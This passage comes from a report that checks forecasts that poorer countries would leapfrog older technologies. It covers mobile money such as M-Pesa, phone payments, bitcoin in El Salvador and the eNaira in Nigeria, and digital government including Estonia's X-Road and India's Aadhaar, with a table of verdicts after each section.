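| Goldemberg and colleagues, 1985: people in developing countries could live like western Europeans of the 1970s on 1 kilowatt each | 2020 | Not a leapfrogging claim; a scenario, roughly right about average energy use but not about living standards |
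| Shell's scenario team, undated: China's energy use will grow more slowly than rich countries' did | None | Not a leapfrogging claim; an undated assumption that van Benthem's data did not support |
| Scenarios in the IPCC's 2022 report: Africa will reach about today's world average income on less than 0.8 kilowatts per person | 2050 | Not a leapfrogging claim; scenarios, with no precedent among countries that have reached that income |

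## Mobile money instead of bank branches and cards

Bank branches looked easier to skip than heavy energy use, because a payment only changes two account balances and a phone can send the instruction. In March 2007 the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which let people store money on a phone and send it to other phones without a bank account. By late 2009 more than 7 million people had signed up, according to *Scenarios for Branchless Banking in 2020* (2009), a study by CGAP, a group based at the World Bank that promotes financial services for poor people.

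The study also estimated that Kenya would have had to invest about $2 billion, six times all its banks' pre-tax profits in 2008, to have as many branches and cash machines per person as a middle-income country. M-Pesa instead paid existing shopkeepers to handle cash. It had more than 11,000 of these agents, four times the country's branches and cash machines combined.

### How mobile money works

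A mobile money account is a balance that a phone company, or sometimes another firm, records for a customer. Customers deposit and withdraw cash through agents. The money backing the balances sits in a trust account at an ordinary bank.

Suppose two shopkeepers work as agents, one in Nairobi and one in a village. Each pays 50,000 shillings into the trust account, and the phone company credits each with 50,000 shillings of electronic money. A taxi driver gives the Nairobi agent 2,000 shillings in cash, and she transfers 2,000 from her phone to his. He sends it to his mother, who transfers it to the village agent and receives 2,000 in cash. Ignoring fees, the Nairobi agent now has 48,000 in electronic money and 2,000 more in cash than before, while the village agent has 52,000 in electronic money and 2,000 less in cash. The trust account has held 100,000 throughout.

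If the phone company goes bankrupt, its creditors should have no claim on the trust account, though customers could still lose money if the bank failed. The bigger everyday problem is that the Nairobi agent will eventually run out of electronic money and the village agent out of cash. CGAP found that agents had to make frequent, time-consuming trips to a bank branch to fix this. Mobile money replaced the branch for customers, but agents still needed it. Similarly, mobile phones replaced the wire to each home, but the network still needed cables between towns.

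### The forecasts

CGAP consulted 194 people from more than 30 countries about the coming decade. It called the growth of "branchless banking", which includes bank agents with card readers as well as mobile money, "inevitable in most countries". It thought most people who then lacked formal financial services could conceivably have some way to pay electronically by 2020, but was unsure whether they would use it to save or borrow.

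CGAP did not expect branches to disappear. Kenya's banks had almost doubled their branches since 2003, and cash machines had increased sevenfold. Its study also cited a 1995 warning that banks would "suffer the same fate as the dinosaur" within five years unless they stopped relying on branches, but many countries had more branches a decade later.

In October 2013, World Bank president Jim Yong Kim called for universal access to financial services by 2020. He expected electronic money, debit cards and cheap bank accounts to help. Others put more weight on phones. Brookings described high expectations, without saying whose, that mobile money could reach the 2.5 billion people without bank accounts in "as little as a decade".

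Bill and Melinda Gates, whose foundation had helped pay for the spread of mobile money, made a more specific forecast in their 2015 annual letter, *Our Big Bet for the Future*. They predicted that by 2030 two billion people without bank accounts would be "storing money and making payments with their phones" (quoted in Quartz), and that mobile money companies would offer everything from interest-bearing savings accounts to credit and insurance.

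### Accounts and active use

The best evidence on who has an account is the World Bank's Global Findex (2025), a survey of about 145,000 adults in 141 economies during 2024. It found that 79 percent of adults worldwide had an account with a bank, a similar institution or a mobile money company, up from 51 percent in 2011. About 1.3 billion adults had no account.

Most people who gained accounts did not skip banks. In low- and middle-income countries, 57 percent of adults have only a bank account, 14 percent have both a bank account and a mobile money account, and about 4 percent have only mobile money. The survey counts credit unions, microfinance institutions and post offices as banks. But mobile money accounts for much of the recent growth. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of adults with any account rose by about as much as the share with mobile money.

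Even in sub-Saharan Africa, where mobile money has done best, about as many adults have a bank account as have mobile money. Forty percent of adults there have mobile money, and half of those have no other account. Since people with only mobile money make up a third of the region's account holders, roughly 60 percent of adults must have some kind of account, and about 40 percent must have a bank account.

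In 19 countries, all in sub-Saharan Africa, more adults rely on mobile money alone than have a bank account. They include Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire, Tanzania, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Kenya is not among them, because so many Kenyans also have a bank account. Even in 2008, soon after M-Pesa started in Kenya, only 30 percent of its users had previously lacked a bank account.

Mobile money has reached men and women more evenly than banks have. In sub-Saharan Africa, men are 11 percentage points more likely than women to have a bank account, but there is no significant gender gap in having only a mobile money account. Mobile money can't easily reach people without phones, though, and about half of the region's adults without an account don't own a phone.

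Company records give much larger numbers than the survey, for the same reason that mobile subscriptions outnumber phone owners. *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi 2026), written for GSMA, counted 2.3 billion registered accounts at the end of 2025. Customers had used only 593 million of them, or 26 percent, in the previous month, and 894 million in the previous three months. The three-month figure is close to the survey's finding that 15 percent of the world's adults, a little over 900 million people, have mobile money.

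CGAP's cautious forecast was about right. In low- and middle-income countries, the share of adults with an account rose from 42 percent in 2011 to about 69 percent in 2021, so the share without one fell by nearly half.

### Payments, savings, credit and insurance

CGAP was also right to separate payments from other services. More than $2 trillion passed through mobile money accounts in 2025. Transfers between people and purchases of phone credit made up 43 percent of that, and cash deposits and withdrawals made up 37 percent. Payments to shops and other businesses were the fastest-growing use, but at $155 billion they were only about 7 percent of the total. Much of the money is still deposited as cash and later withdrawn as cash. In December 2025, customers withdrew 76 cents in cash for every dollar of cash they deposited.

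Saving through mobile money has grown quickly in some countries. Half of adults in Kenya and Uganda saved in a mobile account in 2024, compared with 23 percent in Tanzania. In Uganda, 40 percent of adults saved in a mobile account and no other formal account. Mobile accounts suit people who want to put aside small sums often, because an agent is usually closer than a bank. But Bill and Melinda Gates predicted savings accounts that pay interest, which is different from keeping a balance.

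Lending is harder for a phone company to provide. Banks lend out their customers' deposits, but regulators almost everywhere forbid mobile money companies to do the same with customers' balances. As a result, 82 percent of the companies in Storchi's survey that offer credit do so through banks and other financial institutions, which make the loans without customers having to visit a branch.

Most mobile money loans are tiny and short-term. Nearly 80 percent of the companies that lend offer loans of up to $20, and borrowers typically have to repay within a month. In Kenya, 32 percent of adults borrowed through mobile money in 2024, and they made up 86 percent of all formal borrowers. Across sub-Saharan Africa only 7 percent of adults did, the same as in 2021, and in Tanzania the share fell from 11 to 6 percent.

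Insurance has spread least. In GSMA's survey, 43 mobile money companies offered it in 2025, compared with 47 that offered savings and 52 that offered credit. Insurers see 3 billion people as the market for small, cheap policies, but only about 12 percent of them had one from any seller in 2023.

### Whether M-Pesa reduced poverty

The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack published the best-known estimate of M-Pesa's benefits in *Science* in 2016. They had followed Kenyan households since 2008 and interviewed about 1,600 of them again in 2014. They compared households that gained many M-Pesa agents within a kilometer of home between 2008 and 2010 with households that gained few. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because richer people signed up first.

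By 2014, people were spending more and fewer were poor in areas where more agents had opened. Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 percent of all Kenyan households, out of poverty. The effect was larger in households headed by women. Suri and Jack also estimated that M-Pesa had helped 185,000 women move from farming to business as their main occupation.

An earlier study by the same pair suggests how this could happen. After a shock such as illness or a failed harvest, households without M-Pesa cut their spending by about 7 percent, while users hardly cut theirs because relatives sent them money.

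In a 2019 critique, the development researchers Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere argued that the study left out existing traders who lost customers to the new businesses, people who fell into debt through phone loans, and the profits that went from poor communities to Safaricom's shareholders. They also doubted that the comparison between areas could isolate M-Pesa's effect.

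The last objection is the most serious, because Safaricom did not place agents at random, and shopkeepers may have become agents in places that were about to prosper anyway. Suri and Jack checked that the growth in agents was unrelated to how households had been doing beforehand, which weakens the objection but can't rule it out. Their measure of household spending would include losses by traders in the sample, but not losses in the comparison areas. The debt objection applies more to later years, because Safaricom's main loan service began only in late 2012 and a survey in 2014 could reveal little about its long-term effects.

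A randomized trial in Bangladesh avoids the problem of where agents open. Jean Lee, Jonathan Morduch and colleagues (2021) taught some families, but not others, to use a mobile money service called bKash. Each family had a member who had moved to Dhaka for work. Migrants in the trained group sent home 26 percent more, and their rural relatives spent 7.5 percent more and were less likely to be extremely poor. But the migrants reported worse health, perhaps because they worked longer hours. The trial makes Suri and Jack's result more believable, although it doesn't confirm their number for Kenya.

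### How often copies of M-Pesa took off

M-Pesa's success led many others to copy it. Rea and Nelms (2017), in *Mobile Money*, counted 270 new services in 92 countries since 2007. But *Seeking Fertile Grounds for Mobile Money* had already noted in January 2009 that others were finding M-Pesa's success difficult to repeat. It attributed that success partly to the large number of Kenyans who already sent money home from the cities.

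Customers won't join a mobile money service without agents nearby, and shopkeepers won't become agents without customers. According to CGAP, a typical agent in a slum or rural area made a profit of $5.01 a day from M-Pesa, and agents handled about 86 transactions a day, so they made roughly 6 cents on each. Selling phone credit earned the same shopkeeper $1.55 a day. At that rate, an agent would need about 27 transactions a day to earn as much from mobile money. Agents in the Philippines, where mobile money started earlier, had far fewer customers and struggled to make enough.

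Evans and Pirchio (2015) compared 22 developing countries in *An Empirical Examination of Why Mobile Money Schemes Ignite* and found that mobile money had grown rapidly in eight of them (36 percent). The real success rate at the time was probably lower, because they deliberately chose about as many successes as failures and wrote that mobile money had failed in many more countries than it had succeeded in.

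Later figures cover every country with a mobile money service, but the success rate depends on the definition of success. GSMA lists 102 countries and rates the spread of mobile money as at least medium in 60 of them, or 59 percent. In the World Bank's survey, more people relied on mobile money alone than had a bank account in only 19 countries, or 19 percent of the 102. The second measure is closer to leapfrogging, though the survey may have missed a few small countries that would meet it.

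Evans and Pirchio found that regulation was what best distinguished successes from failures. Mobile money usually failed where regulators required banks to run it, demanded a lot of paperwork from new customers or restricted who could be an agent. It was much more likely to succeed where phone companies could run it themselves under light rules. This doesn't prove that regulation was decisive, since countries with strong banks are more likely to protect them and less likely to need an alternative.

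Mobile money can succeed after a slow start, as it did in Tanzania. In 2009 CGAP reported that M-Pesa was doing less well there than in Kenya. After the government let companies other than banks issue electronic money and stopped them from tying agents to a single service, the number of agents grew from 2,757 in 2008 to 280,675 in 2016. Tanzania is now one of the 19 countries.

Governments can also slow mobile money after it has spread. Ghana began taxing electronic transfers at 1.5 percent in May 2022, and people responded by using mobile money less or splitting up their payments. The tax raised much less than the government had hoped, and Ghana repealed it in April 2025.

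### M-Pesa in South Africa and India

Vodacom, a sister company of Safaricom, launched M-Pesa in South Africa in 2010 with a local bank, Nedbank. Vodacom hoped for 10 million users within three years and pointed to the 13 million working South Africans without a bank account. By 2015 the service had about 76,000 active users, and Vodacom closed it in June 2016.

South Africa's banks were already reaching people without accounts. In 2004 the largest banks introduced Mzansi, a cheap basic account with a debit card. CGAP reported that customers had opened more than 6 million of these accounts by 2009, and that most of the customers had never had a bank account. About 40 percent of the accounts had fallen out of use, so Mzansi was only a partial success, but people who wanted an account could get one. Supermarkets also offered cheap money transfers.

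Vodafone, which part-owned Safaricom, launched M-Pesa across India in 2013 with ICICI Bank. Its Indian business closed the service in 2019. Vodafone had less than a quarter of India's mobile customers, while Safaricom had most of Kenya's, so an Indian user's relatives were much less likely to be on the same network. The Indian government was also opening a huge number of bank accounts for the poor, and from 2016 people could send money between those accounts by phone for free.

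CGAP gave South Africa and India as its two examples of countries that allowed only existing financial institutions to issue electronic money. Kenya's central bank had let Safaricom go ahead without a banking license. Someone deciding in 2010 where to copy M-Pesa could have predicted both closures from this difference in regulation and the number of people who already had bank accounts.

### Phone payments in China, India and Brazil

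China and India skipped a different stage, card payments. In rich countries, shoppers moved from cash to cards, and shops bought terminals to read them. Most small shops in China and India never had a terminal. A shopkeeper there can now put up a printed QR code, which costs almost nothing, and customers scan it with their phones to pay.

Alipay and WeChat Pay, China's two main payment apps, spread through Chinese shops in the mid-2010s. Banks there had already issued billions of debit cards, but people used them largely to withdraw cash. China skipped the card terminal, and many people skipped the credit card, but the country did not skip banks, because the apps usually drew on the same accounts as the debit cards.

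In India, bank accounts became widespread only shortly before digital payments did. The central bank told banks to offer basic accounts in 2005, but in some districts more than 85 percent of these were dormant, according to a study cited by CGAP. A much larger campaign to open accounts began in 2014, aided by the national digital identity system. By 2024, 89 percent of Indian adults had an account, up more than 50 percentage points from 2011, according to the World Bank. In 2016 a bank-owned organization launched the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between accounts at any two banks within seconds. By late 2025 it handled about 20 billion payments a month.

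In January 2017 Amitabh Kant, who ran the Indian government's policy institute, predicted that by 2020 India would make debit cards, credit cards, cash machines and card terminals "totally irrelevant". He expected Indians to pay with a thumbprint instead. By 2020 UPI had overtaken cards in number of payments, but India still had more than 200,000 cash machines and hundreds of millions of debit cards. The number of credit cards has grown since. In 2024, fewer than half of account holders in South Asia made digital payments from their accounts.

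Brazil's version, Pix, has spread even faster since the central bank launched it in November 2020, and most Brazilian adults now use it. But Brazil skipped little by adopting it, because cards were already common and by 2005 every municipality had somewhere to bank, after banks made lottery kiosks and shops their agents. Pix replaced cash and older kinds of transfer, mostly for people who already had accounts.

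### Bitcoin in El Salvador and the eNaira in Nigeria

El Salvador tried to skip both banks and ordinary money. In September 2021 it became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender, and required businesses to accept it. According to the law, about 70 percent of the population had no access to traditional financial services, and President Nayib Bukele promised that bitcoin would help bring them into the financial system. The government offered $30 in bitcoin to anyone who downloaded its payment app, Chivo.

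The economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 Salvadoran households in early 2022. More than half of the adults who knew about the app had downloaded it, but most of them stopped using it after spending the $30. Those who kept using it tended to be young, educated men who already had bank accounts. In January 2025 the legislature made accepting bitcoin voluntary, as El Salvador had agreed to do in return for a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

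Nigeria's central bank launched the eNaira, an electronic version of the national currency, in October 2021. It hoped to reach people without bank accounts, but at first only people with bank accounts could sign up. A year later, the IMF economist Jookyung Ree found that 98.5 percent of eNaira wallets went unused in any given week. A shortage of banknotes in early 2023 brought in more users, but in early 2024 the eNaira still made up less than 1 percent of the currency in circulation.

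Malawi and Singapore had earlier plans for electronic payments. According to CGAP, Malawi's central bank began issuing smartcards in 2002, partly to serve people without bank accounts. The larger banks saw the cards as competition and refused to join, and only 90,000 cards were active by 2007. In 2001, Singapore planned to replace cash with electronic legal tender by 2008, but the public preferred cash.

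Government involvement alone doesn't explain these failures, because Pix is also a central bank project and India's central bank supported UPI. Both systems made it easier to move ordinary money between accounts that people already had. To use bitcoin or the eNaira, people had to adopt a new kind of money, and bitcoin's price could fall by a tenth in a day. Salvadorans without bank accounts could already use dollar bills, which every shop accepted.

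### The verdicts

Vodacom's target, which it missed, counts as a leapfrogging claim because the company offered M-Pesa as a substitute for bank accounts that millions of South Africans didn't have. Kant's prediction was also wrong, because cards and cash machines were still in wide use in 2020 and thumbprints never became the usual way to pay.

Bill and Melinda Gates's forecast has four years left, but it is well behind. Fewer than a billion people have mobile money, and many of them already had a bank account. Only about 190 million adults in low- and middle-income countries rely on mobile money alone. The total would be closer to the forecast if it included Indians who have opened a bank account since 2015 and pay from it by phone, but they did not bypass banks.

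Under the twenty-year rule, the Salvadoran and Nigerian claims stay open until 2041, although neither technology has caught on. None of the claims in the table predicted M-Pesa's success. According to VoxDev's *Mobile Money*, a review of the research, M-Pesa's designers began testing it in October 2005 with customers of a microfinance lender, and turned it into a way to send money home only after seeing how people used it.

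| Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Vodacom, 2010: M-Pesa will have 10 million South African users within three years | 2013 | Did not |
| Kant, 2017: India will make cards, cash machines and card terminals irrelevant | 2020 | Did not |
| Bill and Melinda Gates, 2015: two billion people without bank accounts will store money and pay by phone | 2030 | Too early; well behind |
| El Salvador's government, 2021: bitcoin will bring financial services to people without banks | 2041 | Too early; compulsory acceptance ended in 2025 |
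| Nigeria's central bank, 2021: the eNaira will reach people without bank accounts | 2041 | Too early; hardly used |
| CGAP, 2009: branchless banking will grow in most countries, with savings and credit uncertain | 2020 | Not a leapfrogging claim; largely right |
| World Bank, 2013: everyone will have access to financial services | 2020 | Not a leapfrogging claim; about a quarter of adults still had no account in 2021 |

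## Digital government instead of paper administration

Mobile money can work with little more than a list of balances, but most government services depend on records about people and property. Before an office pays an old-age pension, it has to know when the applicant was born and whether anyone else is collecting money in her name. Rich countries kept such records on paper for a century or more, in registers of births, deaths, land and companies, and later copied them onto computers. Many poorer countries never completed their paper registers. UNICEF estimates that governments in sub-Saharan Africa have registered the births of only about half of children under five.

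### What people predicted

In 2002 infoDev, a program based at the World Bank, published a handbook on e-government, the use of computers and the internet to run public offices and deal with citizens. It listed transparency, less corruption and stronger democracy among the benefits. The Pacific Council's *Roadmap for E-government in the Developing World* drew on the experience of officials from poorer countries and focused on the problems they had met. A decade later, the Commonwealth's *Introduction to e-Governance* called e-governance "the new path to improvement and success" for public sectors in both rich and poor countries. These passages don't count as leapfrogging claims because none of them mentions a part of paper administration that a country could skip.

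Later claims were more specific, and each concerned one kind of record. In 2010 the Indian government's new identification authority planned to give 600 million people a number tied to their fingerprints and irises within four years. It said the number, later named Aadhaar, would let poor people without papers prove who they were, so they could skip birth certificates and other paper proof of identity.

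In May 2015 Peter Kirby, president of the American software company Factom, announced that Honduras would record land titles on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is very hard to alter. He said this would let Honduras leapfrog the systems of developed countries. The country would skip the conventional land registry, where buyers have to trust the officials who keep the records. The following year, the World Bank's Identification for Development program argued more generally that countries could leapfrog paper-based identification.

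### How often digital government projects fail

The best-known failure rate for e-government projects in developing countries comes from Richard Heeks, who studies information technology in those countries at the University of Manchester. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) quotes him as saying that 35 percent of the projects were total failures, which governments never put into use or abandoned immediately. Another 50 percent were partial failures, which missed major goals or had serious unwanted effects. The other 15 percent succeeded.

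Heeks pieced this estimate together from small surveys and case reports, not from a random sample. One survey in Heeks (2003), *eGovernment in Africa*, covered eleven projects, of which two failed totally and nine failed partially. Another covered personnel systems in three governments. Heeks wrote that the evidence was "not strong", and that even aid donors rarely seemed to produce evaluations. He had earlier put failures at up to 80 percent, a figure that a University of Manchester paper calls a "guesstimate". In a 2002 paper summarized by The Communication Initiative, he reasoned partly from rich countries, where up to a quarter of information systems failed totally, and thought poorer countries might well do worse.

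Later writers often dropped these warnings and sometimes changed the source. Governance Now, an Indian magazine, attributed the 35, 50 and 15 percent to "a World Bank study". Gronlund and colleagues, in *Understanding eGovernment in Developing Countries*, credited the World Bank with a failure rate of 85 percent, the sum of Heeks's two failure rates. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* then gave similar figures, with about 30 percent total failures and fewer than 20 percent successes, but based them on Heeks and on the Standish Group, an American consultancy. Counting these as separate findings would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

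The World Bank also had better data, from grading roughly 530 of its own information technology projects from 1995 to 2015 on a six-point scale. It rated 27 percent of them moderately unsatisfactory or worse, about the same as for all its projects, but only 35 percent satisfactory or better, compared with 56 percent of all projects. The remaining 38 percent were "moderately satisfactory", so the success rate is 73 percent if that grade counts as success and 35 percent if it counts as partial failure. Both figures are well above Heeks's 15 percent, but the Bank was grading its own work, and it did so at the end of each project, too early to count any systems that staff later abandoned.

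The World Bank's *Digital Governance / GovTech Projects Database* (2015) had grown to 1,499 projects in 149 countries by November 2025. It includes outcome ratings for completed projects, but its catalog entry doesn't give an updated failure rate.

Rich countries have trouble with such projects too. In an American survey that the World Bank cites, technology projects succeeded 59 percent of the time in retail and 18 percent in government. The University of Manchester's *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales* describes the British health service's £12.4 billion computer program as possibly the largest e-government failure in the world.

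None of these rates belongs in the base rate for leapfrogging, because many of the projects computerized offices that already worked on paper. Even a project that fully succeeded might not have skipped a stage of technology.

### What Estonia skipped

People who think a country can go straight to digital government usually mention Estonia. It left the Soviet Union in 1991 with little money and few modern computers, and a decade later its cabinet met without paper and its citizens filed taxes online. It came second of 193 countries in the United Nations' 2024 e-government ranking (United Nations' *Denmark, Estonia and Singapore top the 2024 UN E-government ranking* (2024)).

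Estonia's best-known system is X-Road, which has connected government databases since 2001. Each agency keeps its own records. When an official handling a parental benefit needs the parent's wages, the software sends a signed and encrypted request to the tax authority. The tax authority's system checks that the official's agency has permission, returns the answer and logs the exchange. The parent doesn't have to fill in the figure, but this works only if the population register already lists the child and the employer has reported the wages.

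Estonia had those records. Soviet offices had kept extensive files on residents, and in the early 1990s the new state gave people personal identification codes and issued new passports. It passed a database law in 1997 and a digital signature law in 2000, then introduced electronic identity cards in 2002. Nearly all adults could read, a cybernetics institute in Tallinn had employed computer scientists since 1960, and a national program started putting computers in schools in 1997. Private banks had already taught many customers to log in securely, and the tax office let people use their bank logins.

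Estonia skipped an early stage of computerization. It had few old government mainframes to maintain or connect, and its people went from cash to electronic payments with little use of checks. Arriving late gave it a real advantage, as it did Amsterdam with electric street lamps, but this kind of advantage wouldn't let a country do without paper administration.

### Aadhaar in India

India had far more people without good records than Estonia did. To get an Aadhaar number, a resident gives ten fingerprints, scans of both eyes and a photograph. A central computer compares them with everyone else's so that nobody can enroll twice under different names. The issuing authority reached its target of 600 million numbers in 2014, roughly on time, passed a billion in 2016, and has now issued about 1.4 billion.

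Very few of these people lacked papers. Someone without documents could enroll if an approved "introducer" vouched for them, but according to figures the authority released in 2015, only about 219,000 of 835 million holders (0.03 percent) had enrolled that way. The rest had shown existing documents. Paper records also kept spreading. In India's national health surveys, the share of children under five with a registered birth rose from 41 percent in 2005–06 to 80 percent in 2015–16. People born in or after October 2023 need a birth certificate to prove their date and place of birth when they apply for Aadhaar.

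The World Bank's 2016 report said Aadhaar could save the Indian government more than $11 billion a year, but the economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera traced this number to an estimate of how much money the government transferred, not how much it saved. The government also credited Aadhaar and direct payments with large savings on cooking gas subsidies. India's national auditor found that about 92 percent of the fall in those subsidies came from cheaper oil.

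The best evidence on what Aadhaar did for welfare comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, where poor households buy subsidized grain at ration shops. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar worked with the state government, which randomly chose where shops would start checking customers' fingerprints first. The experiment covered areas with 15 million beneficiaries. By themselves, the checks didn't reduce theft of grain, because a shopkeeper could still confirm a customer's identity and hand over less than she was owed. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand received 10 percent less grain on average.

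The state then used the electronic records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have in stock, and reduced its deliveries accordingly. Theft fell substantially, but so did the amount of grain that reached customers. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. This second reform was not randomized in the same way as the fingerprint checks, so its effects are less certain.

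Jharkhand had also canceled ration cards between 2016 and 2018 to remove "ghost" beneficiaries who existed only on paper. The Wire reported that the same economists found that close to 88 percent of the canceled cards in their sample belonged to genuine households.

Biometric identification can work better than this. The same researchers had earlier run a randomized trial in Andhra Pradesh, where the state used fingerprint smartcards to pay pensions and wages from a public employment program. Payments arrived faster, less money went missing and people did not lose access. Andhra Pradesh let officials pay people whose cards or fingerprints didn't work, while Jharkhand made the checks much harder to avoid. After comparing the two programs, Muralidharan and colleagues made safeguards their first recommendation, which in practice means keeping a manual procedure alongside the digital one.

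### Biometric voter registration in Africa

Countries with a reliable population register can use it to produce a list of voters. Many African countries have no such register, so their election commissions have bought portable kits with a laptop, camera and fingerprint scanner to build a voter list in a few weeks.

The kits registered people quickly, but they were expensive. Nigeria budgeted 87.7 billion naira (about $585 million at the time), or about $8 for each of the 73.5 million voters it registered in early 2011. Kenya's 15,000 kits cost between $80 million and $100 million, or roughly $6 for each of the 14.3 million people it registered before the 2013 election. The lists also go out of date without records of deaths and moves. Ghana built a biometric list in 2012 and started again with new equipment in 2020.

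Using the technology on election day has been harder. In Kenya in March 2013, many of the devices for checking voters' fingerprints failed because batteries ran out or staff lacked the passwords, and officials went back to printed lists. The system for sending in results also broke down. In Nigeria's 2015 election, card readers couldn't read many people's fingerprints, including President Goodluck Jonathan's. The electoral commission allowed manual checks and extended voting to a second day at about 300 of roughly 150,000 polling places.

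Some failures may have been deliberate. In Ghana's 2012 election, Miriam Golden, Eric Kramon and George Ofosu sent observers to randomly chosen polling stations. Fingerprint machines were about half as likely to break down where an observer was present, and fraud was more common at stations where the machines broke down. Officials have more discretion over who votes when a machine fails, and some evidently wanted that discretion.

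The economists Alan Gelb and Anna Diofasi calculated that the kits could still be worth their cost if they made violence after an election even a few percentage points less likely. Nigeria's card readers probably made it harder to invent voters in 2015, when an incumbent president lost for the first time in the country's history.

South Africa had an easier task in 1999. It registered 18.4 million voters in nine days with bar-code scanners, according to a Microsoft account that Heeks quotes. The scanners read a code in each voter's identity book, so the state had already identified the voters on paper.

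### How closely scores follow income

The United Nations scores every member state's digital government from 0 to 1 by averaging three indexes, for online services, telecommunications and education. In UN DESA's *E-Government Survey 2024*, the world average was 0.64. Europe averaged 0.85 and Africa 0.42.

The score is linked to income partly because of how the UN calculates it. Two-thirds of the score comes from internet connections and schooling, which richer countries have more of regardless of what their ministries do. A country with perfect online services and 0.4 on each of the other two indexes would score only 0.6, below the world average.

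Several countries scored much higher than their income would suggest. Ukraine (0.88), Mongolia (0.85) and Uzbekistan (0.80) all had average incomes of about $6,000 a year or less. But all three are former communist states that inherited high literacy and bureaucracies that kept files on nearly everyone, so they are poor examples of skipping the paper stage. India (0.67) and Bangladesh (0.66) are better examples, because they scored slightly above the world average even though many of their people had lacked basic documents a generation earlier.

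A high score also doesn't mean people use the services. The World Bank's *GTMI 2025 Launch Event Presentation* (2025), which introduces a similar index, notes that most economies have trouble tracking usage. It also finds that the gap between countries is widening. About 70 percent of economies in Europe and Central Asia are in the top group, compared with 13 percent in Africa, according to the World Bank's *Bridging the gap in GovTech*.

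### Why a website is easier to copy than an administration

Anyone can download X-Road's code for free, and Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan have built their own systems from it. But the code comes without the records, the laws that make an electronic answer binding, or the clerks who register deaths within a few days. Heeks (2003) argues in *Causes of E-Government Success and Failure* that projects fail when there is a large gap between what the design assumes and what the office is like. He compares the two on seven points, including information, skills, management, and people's aims and values.

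In digital government projects, the aims of the people involved can matter more than the equipment. Heeks describes a city government in southern Africa that introduced a computer system for land licenses but never used it, largely because powerful people were profiting from the old procedure. Leaders of a fisheries ministry in East Africa made their decisions on political grounds, so they ignored a new system that produced scientific data for them. By contrast, Johannesburg's council succeeded with an internal website, which it built cheaply, mostly with equipment and skills it already had.

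Replacing clerks with computers can also make less financial sense in poorer countries. Heeks wrote that African public-sector wages could be a tenth of Western ones or less, while computing cost two to three times as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system replaces ten clerks. In a rich country the clerks cost $400,000 a year and the system $200,000, so the government saves half. In a poor country the clerks cost $40,000 and the system $400,000. Computers have become much cheaper since 2003, but the cost of skilled programmers and maintenance has not fallen nearly as fast. A government with low-paid clerks therefore needs a reason to digitize other than saving wages, such as speed or less theft.

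Optimists reply that a country doesn't have to fix its administration first, because a digital system can force the administration to change. Nairobi's water company, for example, received about 400 complaints a month before it introduced a digital complaints system in 2013, and about 3,000 afterwards. Managers could see which staff had left complaints open, and they used the data when deciding bonuses. The share of complaints resolved rose from 46 to 94 percent. The Indian state of Karnataka went further and changed the law so that all departments had to use its online system for government contracts.

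In both cases somebody in charge wanted the change and could reward or compel the staff. In Pakistan's Punjab province, the government phoned and texted citizens to ask whether officials had demanded bribes. Officials responded by recording wrong phone numbers, and 40 percent of the numbers recorded for people registering property were invalid. Across 11 countries in eastern Europe and Central Asia, the World Bank found that, on average, online contracting had no effect on how often firms faced demands for bribes. Online tax filing did save firms time. In Kenya, the time needed to prepare and pay taxes fell from 432 hours a year to 202. But in eight of the European and Central Asian countries, tax officials visited firms as often as before, on average.

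Zahid Hasnain reports in the World Bank's *Has e-government improved governance?* that the Bank's own e-government projects also did better in countries with stronger institutions, even after allowing for income. This is a correlation, and well-run governments may choose easier projects, but it still counts against the idea that digital systems help most where administration is weakest. Digital systems seem able to speed up a reform that leaders already want, but there is little evidence that they can start one.

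### The verdicts

The Indian authority's claim partly came true. It met its enrollment target, but almost everyone who enrolled used paper documents to get their number, and birth registration spread at the same time. The same kind of technology reduced theft in Andhra Pradesh but cut off eligible families in Jharkhand.

The Honduran land project stalled before the end of 2015. A blockchain can show that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the entry was correct, so somebody still had to find out who owned each plot. The claim had no deadline, so it stays open until 2035.

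In 2003, Heeks predicted that most Africans would need another person's help to use e-government in the medium term, because they would not have their own internet access. He was right, since most Africans still don't go online on a device of their own.

| Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| India's identification authority, 2010: 600 million people will get a digital identity, including those without papers | 2014 | Partly; mixed benefits |
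| Kirby, 2015: Honduras will leapfrog conventional land registries with a blockchain | 2035 | Too early; stalled within a year |
| World Bank, 2016: countries can leapfrog paper-based identification | 2036 | Too early |
| Heeks, 2003: most Africans will need someone else's help to use e-government | 2023 | Not a leapfrogging claim; right |
| Kenya's election commission, 2013: electronic devices will identify voters at polling stations | 2013 | Not a leapfrogging claim, since Kenya already had printed lists; failed widely |
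| Commonwealth, 2013: e-governance is the new path to success for public sectors | 2033 | Not a leapfrogging claim; names no stage to skip |

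## Services and 3D printing instead of factories

Skipping factories would be a bigger change than skipping bank branches or paper records, because factories gave people jobs as well as goods. Manufacturing employed about 45 percent of British workers before the First World War, and 28 percent of South Korean workers as late as 1989. Since about 2000, governments and economists have predicted that poorer countries could grow rich without employing such a large share of workers in manufacturing, usually by moving directly from farming to services. A more speculative idea was that 3D printers would let people make goods without factories.

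### What factories offered poor countries

A factory can employ people with little schooling. Someone who grew up on a farm can learn within weeks to sew one seam of a shirt. Bangladesh's garment industry employs about 4 million people, few of whom could have found work at a software company.

Factories can also sell to the whole world. A village barber earns only what the villagers can pay, so opening more barbershops soon stops raising anyone's income. But a small country's shirt factories can double their output and still supply only a tiny part of the world market.

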